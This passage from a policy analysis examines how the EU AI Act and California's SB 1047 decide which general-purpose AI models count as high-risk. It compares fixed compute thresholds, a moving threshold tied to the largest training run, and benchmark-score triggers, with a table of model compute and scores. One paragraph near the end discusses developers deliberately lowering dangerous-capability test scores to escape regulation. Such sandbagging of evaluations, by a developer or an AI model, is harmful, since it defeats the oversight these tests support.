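Designation reduces misses because the European Commission can place a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class at any level of compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, cover the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, inputs and outputs, capabilities and users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or its ability to use tools can be decisive, which matters for models that act as agents.

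*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that these criteria are still too narrow. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but a mediocre model can do widespread damage if enough institutions depend on it. For example, if thousands of employers and lenders used the same biased model, the same people could be denied jobs and loans by all of them.

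The Act leaves some room to designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 allows designation for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the presumption about business users suggests that reach can be enough. But the Act's definition of systemic risk still refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider could challenge a designation based only on reach.

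The same problem affects downloadable models. Kimi K2.5 scores 10 points below GPT-5.5, so its developer could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. The Commission would have had a stronger case when the model came out in January 2026, but people could already download it by then. Designation could put duties on the developer, but it would not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

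There is no official sign that the Commission has accepted a rebuttal or designated a model. The Act requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain how to submit notifications and request reassessment, but include no such list. Its July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), doesn't name any designated models either, which casts doubt on reports of designations in May. The Commission could have decided on a rebuttal privately, since Article 52 doesn't require it to announce each decision.

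According to the press release, one reason designation may have been slow to start is that the 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so there was hardly any chance of an alert before then.

Designation also takes staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will be above the threshold at the end of 2026, or about two for each member of the unit, not counting the much larger number below the threshold. Designation can be slow even when the numbers are clear, as it was for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act.

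The Commission can also learn about models below the threshold by asking their providers for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes formal requests that the AI Office sent to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. If the office also asks other providers for test results, it could find candidates for designation without testing every model itself. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, however, the European Commission says it still prefers to check compliance through technical discussions with companies.

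A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. A mistaken designation could therefore last at least six months unless the provider won in court.

### Changing the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when a change is necessary, and it had not made one more than two years after the Act became law.

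The governments that wanted a change mostly cared about false alarms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission promised to brief governments in September 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that it still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

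The Commission's science service coordinated six expert reports on classifying general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds, between September 2024 and June 2025 (JRC, 2025). Even with this advice, it is hard to decide which way to adjust a compute threshold. As Heim and Koessler had noted, falling compute prices are a reason to raise it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it.

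The Act lets the Commission avoid this problem by using the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators alongside the compute figure. It could raise the threshold to exempt weak models and use benchmarks to catch strong ones below it. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. If the Commission follows that order and raises the threshold first, it will capture fewer weak models but, for now, still miss strong ones below the threshold.

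California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, though it must do so every year. Its first recommendation is due by January 2027. If the legislature adopted it that year in an ordinary bill, the change would take effect in January 2028. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds in that year.

Legislators hesitate to let an agency change a law's scope. Arnold and Bernardo identify three worries: companies may be unable to plan, the agency may extend the law to things legislators never meant it to cover, and it may lack the expertise to choose a good threshold. They recommend reviews at fixed intervals, adequate staff and access to experts, and a clause stating the law's purpose, to limit what the agency can change. Such a clause might require the agency to exclude models it is confident pose little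 risk.

An agency also needs power over every part of the trigger. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Arnold and Bernardo say that the final version provided for no updates except an inflation adjustment, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite a provision under which a state agency would have updated the threshold from January 2027. Lowering the compute figure alone might have achieved little. At the optimistic 2024 rental price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, a model trained with less than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have cost under $100 million, so it would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute figure.

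### A line that moves with the largest training run

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, so the threshold would rise without an official having to change it. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

The count stays stable because it depends on how developers divide their computation, not on how much they have. If models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90% of the year's training computation, and the average one takes 6%, there are 15 of them. Doubling everyone's computation leaves both percentages unchanged. The count does depend on the largest model's share. In Kumar and Manning's data, GPT-3 took 46% of the training computation in 2020, but the largest model of 2022 took 15%. When several developers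 train models of similar size, more models are within a factor of ten of the largest.

A stable count helps an agency plan its staffing but doesn't ensure that the rule catches the right models. The line rises with the largest run, while the computation needed for a given ability falls. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, then after two years the line is 25 times higher and the ability takes a ninth of the computation. A model with that ability, which would once have been exactly on the line, would then be 225 times below it. The moving line therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, and it suits duties that only make sense for the few most advanced developers.

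It also makes a company's duties depend on its competitors. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, would be covered. A rival's run of 10^27 would double the threshold and exempt GPT-5, even though GPT-5 had not changed. Since developers keep their largest runs secret, a company might not know where the threshold was. A regulator that received compute figures from all the large developers could publish a new threshold each January, which would give companies a year's certainty and reveal only the size of the largest run.

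### Equivalence and capability tests

An early version of SB 1047 was meant to lower its compute threshold as training became more efficient. The May 2024 draft, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, also covered a model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would have been compared using common benchmarks. If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer in 2026 could have reached that performance with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the clause would have covered its model without a new decision by officials.

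The clause addressed models that a fixed threshold misses, but it would have required developers to compare their plans with a model that perhaps nobody had built. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed 10^26 operations. The legislature removed the clause from the final bill, which used a fixed number of operations and a cost.

A trigger based on a benchmark score would not need to refer to a hypothetical model. Epoch AI's figures show how three kinds of threshold would classify the same models. In this comparison, the moving threshold is a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, and the benchmark threshold of 142 is arbitrary.

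| Model | Training compute | Score | Above 10^25? | Above the moving line? | Score of at least 142? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No | Yes |
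| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No | Yes |

Only the score covers Kimi K2.5 while leaving out GPT-4, which no compute threshold can do. But the score is imprecise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b fall on opposite sides of the cutoff because of a one-point difference, which is too small to show that one is more capable. The score also measures general ability, which is only a proxy for danger. ESM3, which designs proteins, can't take most of the tests behind the score. As the frontier advances, ordinary models would eventually pass a fixed cutoff, and the law would cover more of them every year unless someone updated it.

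The AI Act already contains a capability trigger. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. Read literally, the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission of any general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones, even if its training compute is below that threshold. But Article 51 gives no benchmark or score for these capabilities, so a provider below the threshold can easily conclude that the duty doesn't apply, and the Commission would struggle to prove otherwise.

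When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks" regardless of cost and computation. The main objections to testing for risk directly are that the tests come too late and that developers can game them. A criterion based on expected performance, like the one in SB 1047, reduces the delay because a developer can forecast performance instead of waiting for test results, but honest forecasts may differ.

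The risk of gaming depends on the test. Developers advertise high scores on general benchmarks, so lowering them to escape a law would make their products look worse to customers. A poor score on a test of help with biological weapons would not drive customers away, and may even be good publicity. Developers are therefore less likely to game general benchmarks, but these benchmarks are also less closely related to the danger.

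Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as a first filter, then running capability tests on the models it selects. Like a rule that requires both triggers, this exempts harmless models above the compute threshold but leaves Kimi K2.5, which falls below it, untested.

To catch that model, a law would also need a way to cover models below the compute threshold. A high score on a general benchmark could justify a closer look at any such model, and only the high-scoring models would need the specialised tests. For downloadable models, a regulator could run the benchmark itself, so the developer couldn't withhold the result, but the model would already be public by the time the regulator could test it.
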